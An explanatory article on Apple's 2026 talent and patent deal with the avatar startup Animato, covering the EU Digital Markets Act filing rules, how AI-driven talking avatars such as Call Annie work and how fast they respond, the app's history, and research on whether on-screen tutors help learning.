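# Apple's 2026 deal for staff and patent applications of the AI avatar startup Animato

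## What the EU filing says and how it became public

In January 2026, Apple informed the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, of a deal with Animato, Inc., a small company in the San Francisco area that made avatar software. An avatar is an animated figure that represents a person or a computer program in a conversation. Animato's best-known product, the free app Call Annie, gave the chatbot ChatGPT a talking face. Francesco Rossi founded the company in October 2022, after seven years at Apple. The deal came to light on 19 May 2026, when technology reporters found a short entry about it in the Commission's public database of acquisitions by the largest digital companies.

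According to the entry, Apple may offer jobs to "certain employees" of Animato and hire them. Apple also receives a non-exclusive licence to Animato's intellectual property, so Animato can still use it and license it to others. In addition, Apple acquires Animato's patent applications, which are not yet patents. The rest of the entry describes Animato as a maker of software for virtual avatars in video chats and tutoring, and Apple as a seller of phones, computers, tablets, wearables, accessories and related services. *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato* (Mendes, 2026), an article on the news site 9to5Mac, reproduces all three sentences of the entry.

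Reporters disagreed on how to describe the deal. AppleInsider opened its story by stating that Apple had acquired the firm. Road to VR's *Apple Acquires Key Talent & Patents Behind AI Avatar Company ‘Animato’* explains that Apple is not buying Animato outright, and Mendes made the same point. This reading is correct, since the entry mentions no purchase of shares or transfer of the business. MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* called the deal a "structured acqui-hire". An acqui-hire is a deal whose main purpose is to obtain a company's employees rather than its business. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says that such deals typically involve hiring agreements for key staff and do not always include shares or assets.

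### Why Apple had to report the deal

Apple reported the deal to the European Commission because of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, which places special duties on the largest digital platforms. The duties apply to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, hold or soon hold an entrenched position, and run a "core platform service" through which businesses reach their customers. The law recognises ten kinds of core platform service, including operating systems, web browsers, search engines and virtual assistants.

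Designation depends largely on size. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has had either at least €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Apple is far above these thresholds. According to Apple's web page *European Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, the Commission designated the company for iOS, the App Store and Safari on 5 September 2023, and for iPadOS on 29 April 2024. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists the same four among 23 services run by seven companies.

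Article 14 of the DMA puts the duty to report deals on the gatekeeper, so Animato had nothing to file. The duty applied to Apple from the day of its designation. The European Commission's annual report for 2024 contrasts this with the law's main rules of conduct, which gave gatekeepers six months to comply.

Article 14 applies to any intended "concentration", the EU legal term for a merger or a lasting acquisition of control over all or part of a business. The target, or one of the merging companies, must provide a core platform service or some other digital service, or enable the collection of data. A gatekeeper has to report a deal of any size, even one too small for merger review by the Commission or any national authority, so a deal for a young Californian app maker can appear in a European register. The deal does not have to involve the services for which the Commission designated the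 buyer as a gatekeeper.

Apple's report does not settle whether hiring some of a company's staff and licensing its technology amounts to a concentration. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of how the DMA has worked, notes that gatekeepers had sent in several reports as a precaution, about deals they did not regard as concentrations, including some acqui-hires. The Commission encourages companies to report a deal when there is doubt.

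Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must report after concluding the agreement and before carrying out the deal. For a public takeover bid, the reporting period starts with the announcement, and for the purchase of a controlling stake, it starts with the acquisition of that stake. Article 14 sets no waiting period and requires no approval, so a gatekeeper may go ahead once it has reported, unless ordinary merger law prevents it.

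The Commission must pass the reported information to the member states' competition authorities, which may use it to ask the Commission to examine the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. Article 22 can apply to deals too small for automatic review. A gatekeeper that intentionally or negligently fails to report a deal, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for breaking the DMA's main rules of conduct is 10%.

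Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission’s Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform*, a commentary on the DMA's recitals, identifies four aims for the filing requirement. Three concern the upkeep of the law itself: reviewing who counts as a gatekeeper, adjusting the list of each gatekeeper's services, and monitoring how open digital markets remain to new competitors. Only the fourth, helping national authorities refer deals to the Commission, concerns merger control. An entry in the database therefore doesn't mean that the Commission has objected to a deal or examined it closely.

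### What Apple had to disclose and what the public can read

The Commission knows much more about the agreement than is in the three public sentences. Article 14 sets the minimum contents of a report, and in July 2023 the Commission issued a four-page template that adds to them. The template asks for separate confidential and non-confidential summaries, details of the companies, the deal and any core platform services it concerns, and a declaration that the information is true, correct and complete. Wolters Kluwer criticised the additions as going beyond what the law requires. They include the target's intellectual property and the overlap between its products and the gatekeeper's, which makes them the most interesting part of the template for a deal like this one.

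| Item | Report to the Commission | Public entry on Animato |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the companies | Required by Article 14 | Present |
| Fields of activity | Required by Article 14 | One sentence for each company |
| Nature of the deal | Required by Article 14 | One sentence |
| Reason for the deal | Required by Article 14 | Absent |
| Value of the deal, or an estimate | Required by Article 14 | Absent |
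| Turnover, in the EU and worldwide | Required by Article 14 | Absent |
| Overlap with the gatekeeper's own products | Added by the template | Absent |
| Target's intellectual property and other valuable assets | Added by the template | A mention, without a list |
| Other jurisdictions that have received or should receive a notification | Added by the template | Absent |

The Animato entry describes the nature of the transaction but omits its rationale. This is odd because the European Commission explains on its question-and-answer page about the DMA that the public summary should cover the companies' identity, their fields of activity, and the "nature and rationale" of the transaction. Readers of the database cannot see whatever reason Apple gave the Commission, so every account of why Apple wanted Animato is an inference from the two companies' products and from Rossi's career.

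The missing price is less surprising, because the DMA obliges the Commission to respect companies' legitimate interest in their business secrets and forbids officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy. National competition authorities can use the confidential material for merger control, but that does not make it public.

The entry also does not identify the "certain employees", state how many there are, or record whether Rossi is among them or whether any of them accepted an offer. The confidential report may not include their number or identities either, because Article 14 does not require it to. The law was written for purchases of companies, for which turnover and transaction value are natural measures, but neither is a very good measure of a deal mainly for a group of engineers.

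### The dates

The entry is dated 19 January 2026. AppleInsider thought this was most likely the day Apple filed its details, and not necessarily the day it completed the deal. The European Commission's account supports that reading, since it says the summaries go online together with the "notification date". A completion date would also fit poorly with Article 14, which requires the report to come before the deal is completed. If Apple kept to the rule, the two companies had an agreement by 19 January and carried it out later, on a day the entry does not give. The wording that Apple "will have the right" to make its offers also suggests that the deal was not yet complete.

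The European Commission deliberately waits at least four months after receiving a gatekeeper's report before publishing the summary, as AppleInsider reported and the Commission states on its question-and-answer page. In a staff document, the Commission explains that the delay protects business secrets. The Commission aims to publish summaries one by one as they fall due, but the DMA requires only a yearly list, so it could have held the Animato entry back for longer.

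The press reports date from 19 May, four months after 19 January, and Mendes published at 19:54 UTC that day. Reporters evidently check the database often. MacRumors wrote that it had spotted the filing, while Road to VR credited AppleInsider.

Other Apple deals have become public after a similar delay. On 11 May 2026 MacRumors reported that Apple had bought Patchflyer, the one-person company behind the colour-grading tool Color.io, in January. Later in the year MacTechNews' *Apple übernimmt nächstes KI-Startup* dated Apple's deals with the startups Huxe, Samplab and Ascend.io to June. News of Huxe had broken on 9 October, and news of Ascend.io came at the end of that month. If those June dates come from the database, they too are probably the dates on which Apple reported the deals. Under the four-month rule, a reader who consulted the database on 19 May could see nothing that Apple had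 reported after 19 January.

### How common such reports are

Gatekeepers sent the European Commission 55 reports under Article 14 from 2023 to 2025, according to the Commission's annual report, with 3 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The total does not include the Animato deal because Apple reported it in January 2026. The Commission published the annual report on 21 May 2026, two days after the press found the Animato entry.

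The jump from 3 to 16 exaggerates the growth, because the duty began with the first designations in September 2023 and that year's figure covers less than four months. The rise from 16 to 36 compares two full years. Some of that rise may have come from companies being more willing to report acqui-hires as a precaution, though the Commission does not break the numbers down that way. AI was the focus of the "vast majority" of acquisitions in 2025, according to the European Commission's staff document, and several reports in both 2024 and 2025 concerned the acquisition of talent. The annual report's examples are Google's deals with Upollo, HTC and others, and Amazon's deal with Pixwise.

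Mendes listed similar arrangements between Apple and PromptAI, WhyLabs, Mayday Labs and TrueMeeting, which also worked on digital avatars. In October, Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers* that the Huxe deal was at least the fourth AI-related deal by Apple to appear in the database that year.

Evans (2026), in *Apple acquires Sean Knapp's Ascend.io*, quoted a similar entry, under which Apple may make employment offers to and hire "certain employees" of Ascend.io, receives a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property, and takes over "certain patents" it owns. The terms match those of the Animato entry almost word for word, except that Animato had only patent applications to transfer. Apple's lawyers appear to work from a standard text. The phrase "certain employees" is therefore weak evidence about Animato in particular, because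 it could describe an offer to one engineer or to most of the staff.

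## How Call Annie gave a chatbot a face

The EU entry describes Animato's product as software for virtual avatars, which can be driven by a person or by AI. A person-driven avatar copies a real user's words and facial movements onto an animated figure. An AI-driven avatar, such as Call Annie, gets its words from a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more), and other software works out how the face should move to match them. Digital Trends' *You can now video chat with a ChatGPT AI* contrasted Call Annie with two person-driven products: Apple's Memoji, the cartoon heads that people can wear on FaceTime calls, and Avatarify, which lets someone on a Zoom call appear as Albert Einstein or the Mona Lisa.

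Whether an avatar is person-driven or AI-driven doesn't depend on how realistic it looks. Suppose a woman joins a video call as a cartoon fox. Her iPhone's front camera tracks her eyes, eyebrows, mouth and head, and the fox makes the same movements, much as it would in the LIVE FACE app on the App Store. This avatar is person-driven because its words and expressions are hers. A lifelike newsreader that answers viewers' questions with sentences from a language model is AI-driven, since no person supplies its words or expressions. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven system from the video company Runway that animates any single image, from a photorealistic human to a cartoon mascot.

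*Audiovisual Inputs for Learning Robust, Real-time Facial Animation with Lip Sync* (Navarro, Kneubuehler and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built at the games company Roblox that animates a character from a user's video and voice. With only the voice, such a system would have to estimate the facial movement from the sound, as an AI-driven avatar does, although a person would still be choosing the words. Software that turns speech into facial movement works the same way whether the speech comes from a person or a synthesiser, so work on one kind of avatar can carry over to the other.

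### From a question to a spoken answer

In *This free iPhone app lets you video chat*, Whitney (2023) asked Annie how long it takes to drive from New York City to Washington, D.C. Annie answered, then asked whether he had ever made the drive. An AI avatar usually needs five steps for an exchange like this. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Salesforce, explains the first four.

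First, the software has to detect that the user has stopped talking. A small program called a voice activity detector sorts incoming sound into speech and silence, 32 milliseconds (ms) at a time in the tutorial's version. After 700 ms of silence, it treats the question as finished. A shorter limit would give faster answers but cut off a user who pauses before "Washington" to remember where he is going.

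Second, a speech recogniser turns the question into text. A streaming recogniser produces provisional transcripts while the user is talking and a final one at the end. In the tutorial's design, only the final transcript goes to the third step, in which the language model writes a reply one "token" (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Fourth, a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. It works on whole sentences, so a buffer collects the tokens until it reaches a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space. The buffer has to ignore the full stops in abbreviations such as "Dr.", which could otherwise be mistaken for the end of a sentence, and it holds back anything shorter than ten characters.

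In the last step, software converts the sound of the reply into movements of the avatar's lips, eyes and head, and draws the video frames. The sound and picture have to stay in sync. Viewers can detect a mismatch once the sound is 45 ms early or 125 ms late, according to a broadcasting standard that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Runway's system attaches each slice of sound to its own frames, so the voice stops if the picture freezes.

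Some newer systems replace the first four steps with a single model that takes in and produces speech. This model doesn't generate a face, so the fifth step is still needed.

### How long the user waits

Latency is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply. In human conversation, the average gap between speakers is 208 ms, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Such short gaps imply that listeners plan their reply while the other person is still speaking, as Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues note in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026). A chain that gives the language model only a final transcript cannot do that. Software may not have to match human speed, though. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) cites human-computer interaction research in which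 delays below one second feel fluid and longer ones start to feel disruptive.

The table below illustrates the timing for an answer that takes four seconds to speak. The times for transcription, the language model and speech synthesis are round numbers from Qiu and colleagues, who also set the silence at 700 ms. The times for the face assume software that produces video in 200 ms pieces at twice playback speed.

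| Step | Each step finishes before the next starts | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Silence that marks the end of the question | 700 ms | 700 ms |
| Transcription | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Language model | 800 ms for the whole reply | 300 ms for the first sentence |
| Speech synthesis | 400 ms for the whole reply | 200 ms for the first sound |
| Facial animation | 2,000 ms for four seconds of video | 100 ms for the first piece |
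| Total | 4,300 ms | 1,700 ms |

Streaming saves 2.6 seconds because the user needs only the start of the answer. The software prepares the second sentence while the avatar speaks the first, which works as long as every step runs faster than playback. Streaming doesn't reduce the times in the first two rows as listed here, which make up 1,100 of the remaining 1,700 ms. A real system can recover some of that time by transcribing during the silence.

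Published latency figures often leave out part of the wait. Qiu and colleagues measured 755 ms to the first sound, the sum of 296 ms for the language model's first token, 143 ms to complete a sentence and 316 ms for speech synthesis. This total omits transcription, for which their lowest median was 337 ms, and the 700 ms of silence. With both added and no overlap, the user would wait about 1.8 seconds.

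Popoca Moran and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring at the listener's end. They tested three voice agents without animated faces. In 77 calls with each, their program played recordings of a haulier negotiating freight rates and timed the silence before each reply. The median waits were 2.6 seconds for an agent built with the Pipecat framework, 3.1 seconds for one built with LiveKit, and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, a single speech model from OpenAI. Pipecat's own latency figure was 9% shorter than the listener's wait, and LiveKit's was 22% shorter. Calling an outside tool added roughly another second, more than any difference between the three agents.

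A face lengthens the wait for a reply, but the voice agent causes most of the delay. Agarwal and colleagues measured a median of 2.13 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the avatar's voice, over 43 turns of test conversation. The voice agent took 1.42 seconds, Runway's video system 0.49 seconds, and delivery to the user about 0.19 seconds. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an avatar system with publicly released software, gives a similar budget of 1.757 seconds, with 1.090 for the voice agent and 0.454 for the avatar. Only the avatar's share was measured, and most of the rest came from published reference values. In both cases the face accounts for about a quarter of the delay, so a developer who wants a quicker avatar should look first at the voice agent.

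Interruptions cause a separate delay because the system has already prepared some speech and video when the user cuts in. Runway's character kept talking for a median of 0.78 seconds after the voice agent signalled an interruption. Kravtsov and colleagues calculate that their system adds between 0.305 and 0.505 seconds.

### Two ways to animate a face from speech

The older approach uses a three-dimensional model of a head, made of thousands of points. An artist prepares a neutral face and a set of copies, each with one expression: jaw open, smile, left eyebrow raised, and so on. The software mixes these shapes, often called blend shapes, by giving each one a weight, usually between 0 and 1:

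F = N + w₁(S₁ − N) + w₂(S₂ − N) + …

Here N is the position of a point on the neutral face, S₁ and S₂ are its positions in the expression shapes, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and F is its final position. For example, a point in the middle of the lower lip might be at height 0 on the neutral face, 12 mm lower in the "jaw open" shape and 2 mm higher in the "smile" shape. With the jaw at a weight of 0.5 and the smile at 0.3, the point moves to 0.5 × (−12) + 0.3 × 2 = −5.4 mm. The software does the same calculation for every point on the head in every frame.

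To make the head talk, a neural network uses only the sounds in the speech to set the weights. An "m" needs closed lips, so the jaw weight falls to nearly zero, while an "ah" needs a high one. The network produces only a few dozen numbers per frame, and ordinary graphics software can draw the result. Avatars driven by a person can use the same kind of model, with weights that come from a camera. Training can also take little data. Researchers from NVIDIA and the games developer Remedy trained an early network that turned speech into 3D facial animation on nearly ten minutes of recordings from two actors.

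The other approach starts from a single picture and needs no artist to build a head. Kravtsov and colleagues' system, AVTR-1, begins each session by finding the face in a portrait and storing its appearance. For each frame, a network then predicts 42 numbers from the speech, with 3 for head rotation and 39 for the movement of the brows, eyes and mouth. A second set of networks warps the stored face to fit those numbers and pastes it back into the picture. The system predicts five frames, or 200 ms, at a time. It also uses about 200 ms of speech that has yet to play, which is one reason the avatar adds so much delay.

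The two approaches overlap. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the SadTalker system uses speech to predict the expression and head position of a 3D face model. Others, such as EMO and Hallo, generate the moving portrait directly from the sound, while Wav2Lip edits only the region around the mouth.

Runway's system also generates the picture directly, which can take a lot of computing power. Its model has about 57 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 153 million for the part of AVTR-1 that predicts movement. It produces 24 frames per second at a resolution of 704 × 1088, and each conversation occupies four NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips. AVTR-1 produces 25 frames per second and can run on a gaming card. It runs at 1.24 times the required speed on an RTX 4060 Ti, but at only 0.86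 times on the cheaper RTX 4060, where it would fall behind.

*LeapTalk* (2026) reports an even faster system, which generates up to 200 frames per second on a single graphics chip from one reference picture. A frame rate this high could let the system run on cheaper hardware, but it does not guarantee a quick reply, because the voice agent still has to produce the speech first.

Drawing an avatar's face can take much more computation than deciding how it should move. In *EmbodiedHead* (2026), an avatar system running on an RTX 3090 gaming card needs 83 ms to generate the movement for 100 frames and 1.69 seconds to draw them. A phone has far less computing power available than a gaming card, let alone four H100s.

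### What Animato disclosed about its design

Call Annie grew out of a voice-only phone service, to which the app added a face in April 2023. On the phone line, a chatbot called Samantha, or Sam, answered callers with replies from ChatGPT. Lifehacker tried it just as the developer was changing the name to Annie. The change was evidently hasty, since early users of the video app complained that Annie insisted on being called Samantha.

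Most of the public information about the technology comes from the developers' Reddit post, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new virtual assistant has freaked me out* attributes to the user qwertyflagstop. Đuđić's *You can have video calls with ChatGPT* quotes the post's main technical points. The image generator Midjourney produced the original picture of Annie's face. The app animated her expressions and lip movements "on-device in real-time" to match the generated speech. The post described ChatGPT as supplying the content "right now".

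The animation relied on the Neural Engine, the part of Apple's chips built to run neural networks on the device. Video calls needed an iPhone 12 or later, or a Mac with an M-series chip. Owners of older iPhones could make only audio calls, which suggests that the face was the demanding part of the app. Digital Trends reported that the developers had not put the video version on the web because, they argued, a browser could not use the Neural Engine as efficiently as an installed app.

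Call Annie used the phone's general-purpose processor (CPU) as well as its Neural Engine. On 31 May 2023 Francesco Rossi, Animato's founder, answered questions on the *Call Annie* page of AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. After one user complained that the app heated up their phone, Rossi replied that the avatar rendering "uses a lot of CPU" and that users could save power by switching it off. He also wrote that Animato had designed the avatar to move in a slow, relaxing way. Slow movement may have made the animation easier to get right on a phone, although Rossi did not give that as a reason.

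The five steps of the usual chain make it easier to see how much of the design is still unknown.

| Step | Call Annie in spring 2023 |
|---|---|
| Noticing the end of the question | Unknown |
| Transcription | On the device, according to iDownloadBlog |
| Reply | ChatGPT, from a transcript |
| Speech synthesis | Method and location unknown |
| Facial animation | On the device, from a Midjourney picture; method unknown |

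The evidence for the second row is thin. Digital Trends and Neowin's *This app lets you video chat with a ChatGPT-powered AI* both reported that the developers told Reddit users the app saved no voice recordings and sent only the transcript to ChatGPT. Of the outlets that covered this exchange, only iDownloadBlog added that the phone itself turned the speech into text. The same article states that Call Annie ran entirely on the device, which cannot be right if the transcripts went to ChatGPT. On the phone line, a recorded greeting warned callers that the service transcribed the call, and that transcription must have happened somewhere other than the caller's handset.

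It is also unclear how Animato animated the face. It could have used a neural network to animate the original Midjourney picture directly, but an artist or a program could equally have built a 3D head to match the picture. People's impressions differ, and neither of these two is good evidence. Đuđić thought Annie had the face of a character from a highly detailed video game, which sounds like a 3D model. A user review on the later App Store page for Animato's *Call Annie* called Annie "hyper realistic, but a bit blurry", which sounds more like an animated picture. The method matters for the Apple deal because the two methods require different skills and would leave Animato with different things to license.

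Animato kept adding features after the launch, and by the end of May 2023 a user could take a photo during a call and ask Annie about it. Rossi said the app used an "image captioner", a program that describes a picture in words, and warned that it sometimes gave false information. AppleVis users found that it recognised a ketchup bottle and a polo shirt well. One user was pleased even though it mistook his sleeping dog for a greyhound, which he considered close enough.

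### What reviewers made of it in 2023

Call Annie became known through a video that Chris Frantz posted on Twitter on 26 April 2023. Frantz called the conversation "surprisingly human" and said the video showed the actual response speed. The video had 5.4 million views within two days, according to PetaPixel's *Unsettling App Gives ChatGPT a Face and Lets You Talk to ‘Her’* (2023).

People praised Annie's speed most. iDownloadBlog found the latency surprisingly low, and a user on AppleVis wrote that Annie "replies practically right away", unlike Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In *Video chat with a ChatGPT-powered digital avatar with this free iPhone app*, Siegal (2023) wrote that the quick replies and facial movement together gave Annie a "surprisingly human presence". TechRadar's reviewer noticed a pause before the answers, but it wasn't long enough to be frustrating.

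None of these reviewers published a measured response time. They were comparing the app with typing a question into a chatbot and reading the answer as it appeared, so a delay of one or two seconds could well have felt immediate. The App Store description's promise that Annie would "reply immediately" was the developer's own advertising. The reviews are good evidence that the app felt fast in 2023, but not that Animato had solved a latency problem that companies with data-centre hardware still had in 2026.

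Reviewers complained mostly about Annie's voice. Digital Trends found it robotic, with awkward pauses between phrases, and PetaPixel noticed some odd pronunciation. Whitney agreed that it sounded robotic, "but not so that it ruins the overall experience". There is no sign that Animato had any special expertise in speech synthesis.

Opinions of the face were more mixed. TechRadar's reviewer found the lip sync remarkably good, and Đuđić thought the lips matched the words perfectly. iDownloadBlog's reviewer wanted more realistic expressions. Reviewers disagreed most about what Annie did while the user was talking. Whitney liked how the eyes and mouth moved as though Annie were listening and thinking, and admitted feeling a little guilty about hanging up. TechRadar's reviewer found those moments the most uncomfortable part of the call.

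Listening is hard to animate because the avatar has no speech for its face to match. AVTR-1 feeds the user's voice into the network that moves the face, so the avatar can react to it. It is unclear from the 2023 coverage whether Annie's expressions responded to the user or simply played while the app waited.

A better face would not have fixed the way Annie talked. TechRadar relayed a Reddit user's point that people in conversation interrupt each other and ask follow-up questions. Annie tended to answer with a stream of information, and a chat with TechRadar's reviewer about Annie's yoga habits turned into a history of yoga. The user could say "hold on" to stop it. Long answers are less of a problem in text, which a reader can skim, and the human face made them seem stranger. In a reply that Neowin quoted, the developers called the assistant more of a "proof of concept" than a final version.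 Animato later turned the app towards language lessons.

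## Animato's products and the evidence on avatar tutors

Before he founded Animato, Francesco Rossi worked on running neural networks on Apple's devices. AppleInsider reported that he joined a computer vision department at Apple in May 2015 and, by his own account on LinkedIn, led work there on a software framework. He worked on the software behind face and scene recognition in the Photos app.

Photos recognises people and scenes on the phone itself, so its networks have to be small and fast. Apple reported in an article that the scene-recognition network in iOS 16 had 16 million parameters. On an iPhone 13, it completed all its tasks in under 9.7 milliseconds and used less than 25 MB of memory. The article does not name Rossi among the contributors, so these figures illustrate the kind of problem he worked on rather than his own results.

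His part in other projects is better documented. Apple (2022) thanked a Francesco Rossi and four other people for adapting Transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to the Neural Engine. Their changes made one small language model up to ten times faster on an iPhone 13 and cut its peak memory use by a factor of 14. Patent Leaderboard's *Francesco Rossi* also lists him as a co-inventor on four Apple patents issued in 2022. Judging by their titles, two of them deal with preparing neural networks for special hardware and dividing up their work. A third covers image processing.

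The fourth patent is called "Device text to speech". Reviewers thought Annie's voice was the weakest part of the app, but Animato's founder evidently had some background in speech synthesis.

### The founding and its funding

Rossi founded Animato in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the company's original plan cannot have been to build an avatar for ChatGPT. Its only documented investor is AI Grant, a startup programme created by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. AI Grant's website lists Animato in its first batch and describes it as "video chat with AI characters". The same batch included the search company Perplexity and the code editor Cursor, which both became far better known.

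The amount Animato received is not public. For its 2023 round, AI Grant offered each startup $250,000 through a SAFE, an agreement that gives the investor shares when the company next raises money. It also offered $350,000 of credit on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 of credit with OpenAI, though the first batch may have had different terms. If Animato received similar credits, they would have covered many early conversations on Call Annie. In May 2023 a user on AppleVis wondered who was paying for the app and guessed that OpenAI was supplying its technology as a test.

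### Call Annie, Animato Studio and BeSanta

AppWisp's *CallAnnie*, a page on an app-tracking site, gives 26 April 2023 as the release date, the same day as the video that made the app famous. The app's internal identifier was "ai.animato.callsam", from when the chatbot was called Sam. AppWisp also lists more than 500,000 installs, without explaining how it arrived at the number. Many of those people may have used the app only once.

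In June 2023 Animato released two more characters, Luna and Bro9000, through codes on its Discord server. AppleVis users reported that Luna's voice included breathing and that Bro9000 said "bro" a lot. Within days, anyone could choose between several characters in the app itself. By then Annie could also remember a user's name, but it lost track of a photo after five questions and often kept talking without indicating this. By the end of August people could also talk to the characters on a website, although the user who described it mentioned only their voices.

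The app stayed free to download, but Animato began to sell subscriptions. In about July 2024, the App Store version offered them to British users for £12.99 or £14.99 a month. A few months earlier, version 3.1.1 had let subscribers choose language models from Meta and Anthropic, according to its App Store description, so Annie no longer relied only on ChatGPT. The listing also included the Apple Vision Pro headset as a compatible device, but this is weak evidence of any special interest in headsets, since the app was designed for the iPad and Vision Pro runs many iPad apps.

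In Animato's other two known products, the user controlled the avatar. Animato Studio was a "virtual camera" for the Mac, a program that other software treats as a webcam. Users could appear on a FaceTime or Zoom call as a fantasy figure, a politician, a model or an anime character, and personalise the character with a face swap. Animato also marketed it as a "magic mirror" for recording funny videos to send to friends. Road to VR reported that BeSanta let people record videos of themselves as Santa Claus.

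These two apps got far less attention than Call Annie, but they show that Animato had worked not only on chatbots but also on avatars of the same kind as Apple's Memoji and Personas.

### From AI friend to language tutor

Call Annie began as a general companion. Its launch description introduced Annie as "your new best AI friend" and suggested calling for tutoring, trivia, interview practice, travel advice or comfort after a bad day. Tutoring came first on the list, but language learning was only one of the subjects it covered.

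Later descriptions put languages first. The table shows the name and description in each of six versions. The 2024 dates are approximate because the App Store pages are undated.

| Date | Name in the store | What the description offered |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Call Annie | An "AI friend" for conversation, information and learning |
| About May 2024 | Call Annie: Language Learning | The same friend, for practising English |
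| About July 2024 | Call Annie: Language Learning | Practice in "English and other languages" |
| About October 2024 | CallAnnie: AI Friend Videochat | The same text, plus characters made by other users |
| June 2025 | CallAnnie: Language Learning | A "language learning partner" for English and other languages |
| July 2025 | Annie: Language tutor & friend | A tutor for seven named languages and others |

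AppFollow's *Annie*, which records an update on 18 July 2025, lists the seven languages as English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin and Korean. The change was gradual. In May 2024 the app had a new name and was listed in the store's education category, but most of its description was still the launch text with "practice English" added. One Polish reviewer of that version found that Annie understood Polish perfectly well but replied in English.

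The change was also unsteady. In about October 2024, Animato put "AI Friend Videochat" in the app's name and moved language learning to the subtitle. Animato's *CallAnnie*, the store page for that version, invited users to publish their own characters and offered credits as well as subscriptions. It also disclosed for the first time that the app could use identifiers to track people across other companies' apps and websites. An American user who had created several characters complained that they all had the same personality and female voice, including the men. Another reviewer missed the simplicity of the older versions.

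By the summer of 2025 the description was mostly about languages, with conversation practice, grammar correction and pronunciation tips. Animato still called Annie an "AI buddy" in it and promised a friendly face to anyone who was stressed. AppTail's *AI Language Tutor* records almost the same text under another name, "AI Language Tutor - Call Annie". The repeated renaming looks like a small company's search for the customers most likely to pay, although Animato never explained it.

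### The end of Call Annie

Call Annie closed sometime between the July 2025 update and the May 2026 press reports. MacRumors found that Call Annie and Animato Studio were no longer in the App Store, and that the Call Annie website described the app as discontinued. Road to VR listed BeSanta as defunct too. AppleInsider could not find a website for Animato itself.

Nothing published so far shows why the app closed. MacRumors wrote that the listings disappeared after the acquisition, but it gave no date, and the order of events would not prove that the deal was the cause. The non-exclusive licence would have let Animato keep the app going. The app may have closed because the people who maintained it left, or because it was losing money, which might also have made its founder more interested in an offer from Apple.

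Call Annie had many competitors. In its App Store description, Praktika advertises lifelike AI tutors with their own personalities and accents, in 13 languages. LingoLooper, a game-like app in which learners talk to characters, covers more than 30 languages and dialects and advertises 1.7 million learners. Talkpal offers voice and text practice in more than 130 languages. ChatGPT had also gained speech, and one reviewer on Call Annie's American App Store page who had heard its new voices hoped that Animato could find something as good. These rivals may have made it harder to sell subscriptions, but there are no figures for Animato's revenue or how many users left.

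### Whether a face helps people learn

Annie's July 2025 description promised that users could train their listening and speaking "faster and more naturally" than with text-based apps, but it cited no trial of the app. The public evidence about Call Annie consists of ratings and reviews, which were very good. In Australia, the app averaged 4.76 out of 5 from 390 ratings, including 337 five-star ratings, according to AppTail.

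These ratings show that people liked Annie, but not that they learned a language. Many of the most positive reviews barely mention learning. One Australian called Annie "my companion, my friend, my mental health coach", and an American prayed and read the Bible with another character. People who wrote as language learners were more critical. One said Annie spoke too quickly and in sentences too long for a beginner, another wanted a pause button to have time to read the words, and a third told other learners not to bother.

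Researchers have studied on-screen teaching characters, which they call pedagogical agents, for decades. *Effectiveness of Multimedia Pedagogical Agents Predicted by Diverse Theories* (Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues, 2021) combined 32 comparisons with a total of 2,104 participants. People who learned with an agent did slightly better than people who learned without one, by 0.20 standard deviations. The average student with an agent would therefore outscore about 58% of students without one, compared with 50% if agents had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *How Effective Are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert, 2013), covered 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found almost the same effect, 0.19.

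A more elaborate character did not seem to help. In the 2021 analysis, two-dimensional agents had an average effect of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for three-dimensional ones. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that a cartoon teaches better than a lifelike head, but it gives a company little reason to expect students to learn more from a more realistic face.

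An agent often has a voice as well as a face, so if the comparison group only reads text, the voice could account for all of the benefit in these averages. *The Case for Social Agency in Computer-Based Teaching* (Moreno, Mayer and colleagues, 2001) tested the effects of voice and visibility separately. Students learned to design plants that could survive in different environments, with explanations given as speech or text and the agent either visible or not. They remembered more and solved new problems better when they heard the explanations. Seeing the agent made no difference to their test results, whether it was a cartoon character or a video of a human face.

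That experiment is the best reason to doubt that Annie's face helped anyone learn much, but its agent taught botany from a script, while Annie held open-ended conversations. The advantage of speech is also less certain than the experiment suggests, since Schroeder and colleagues found larger benefits from agents that used on-screen text than from agents that spoke.

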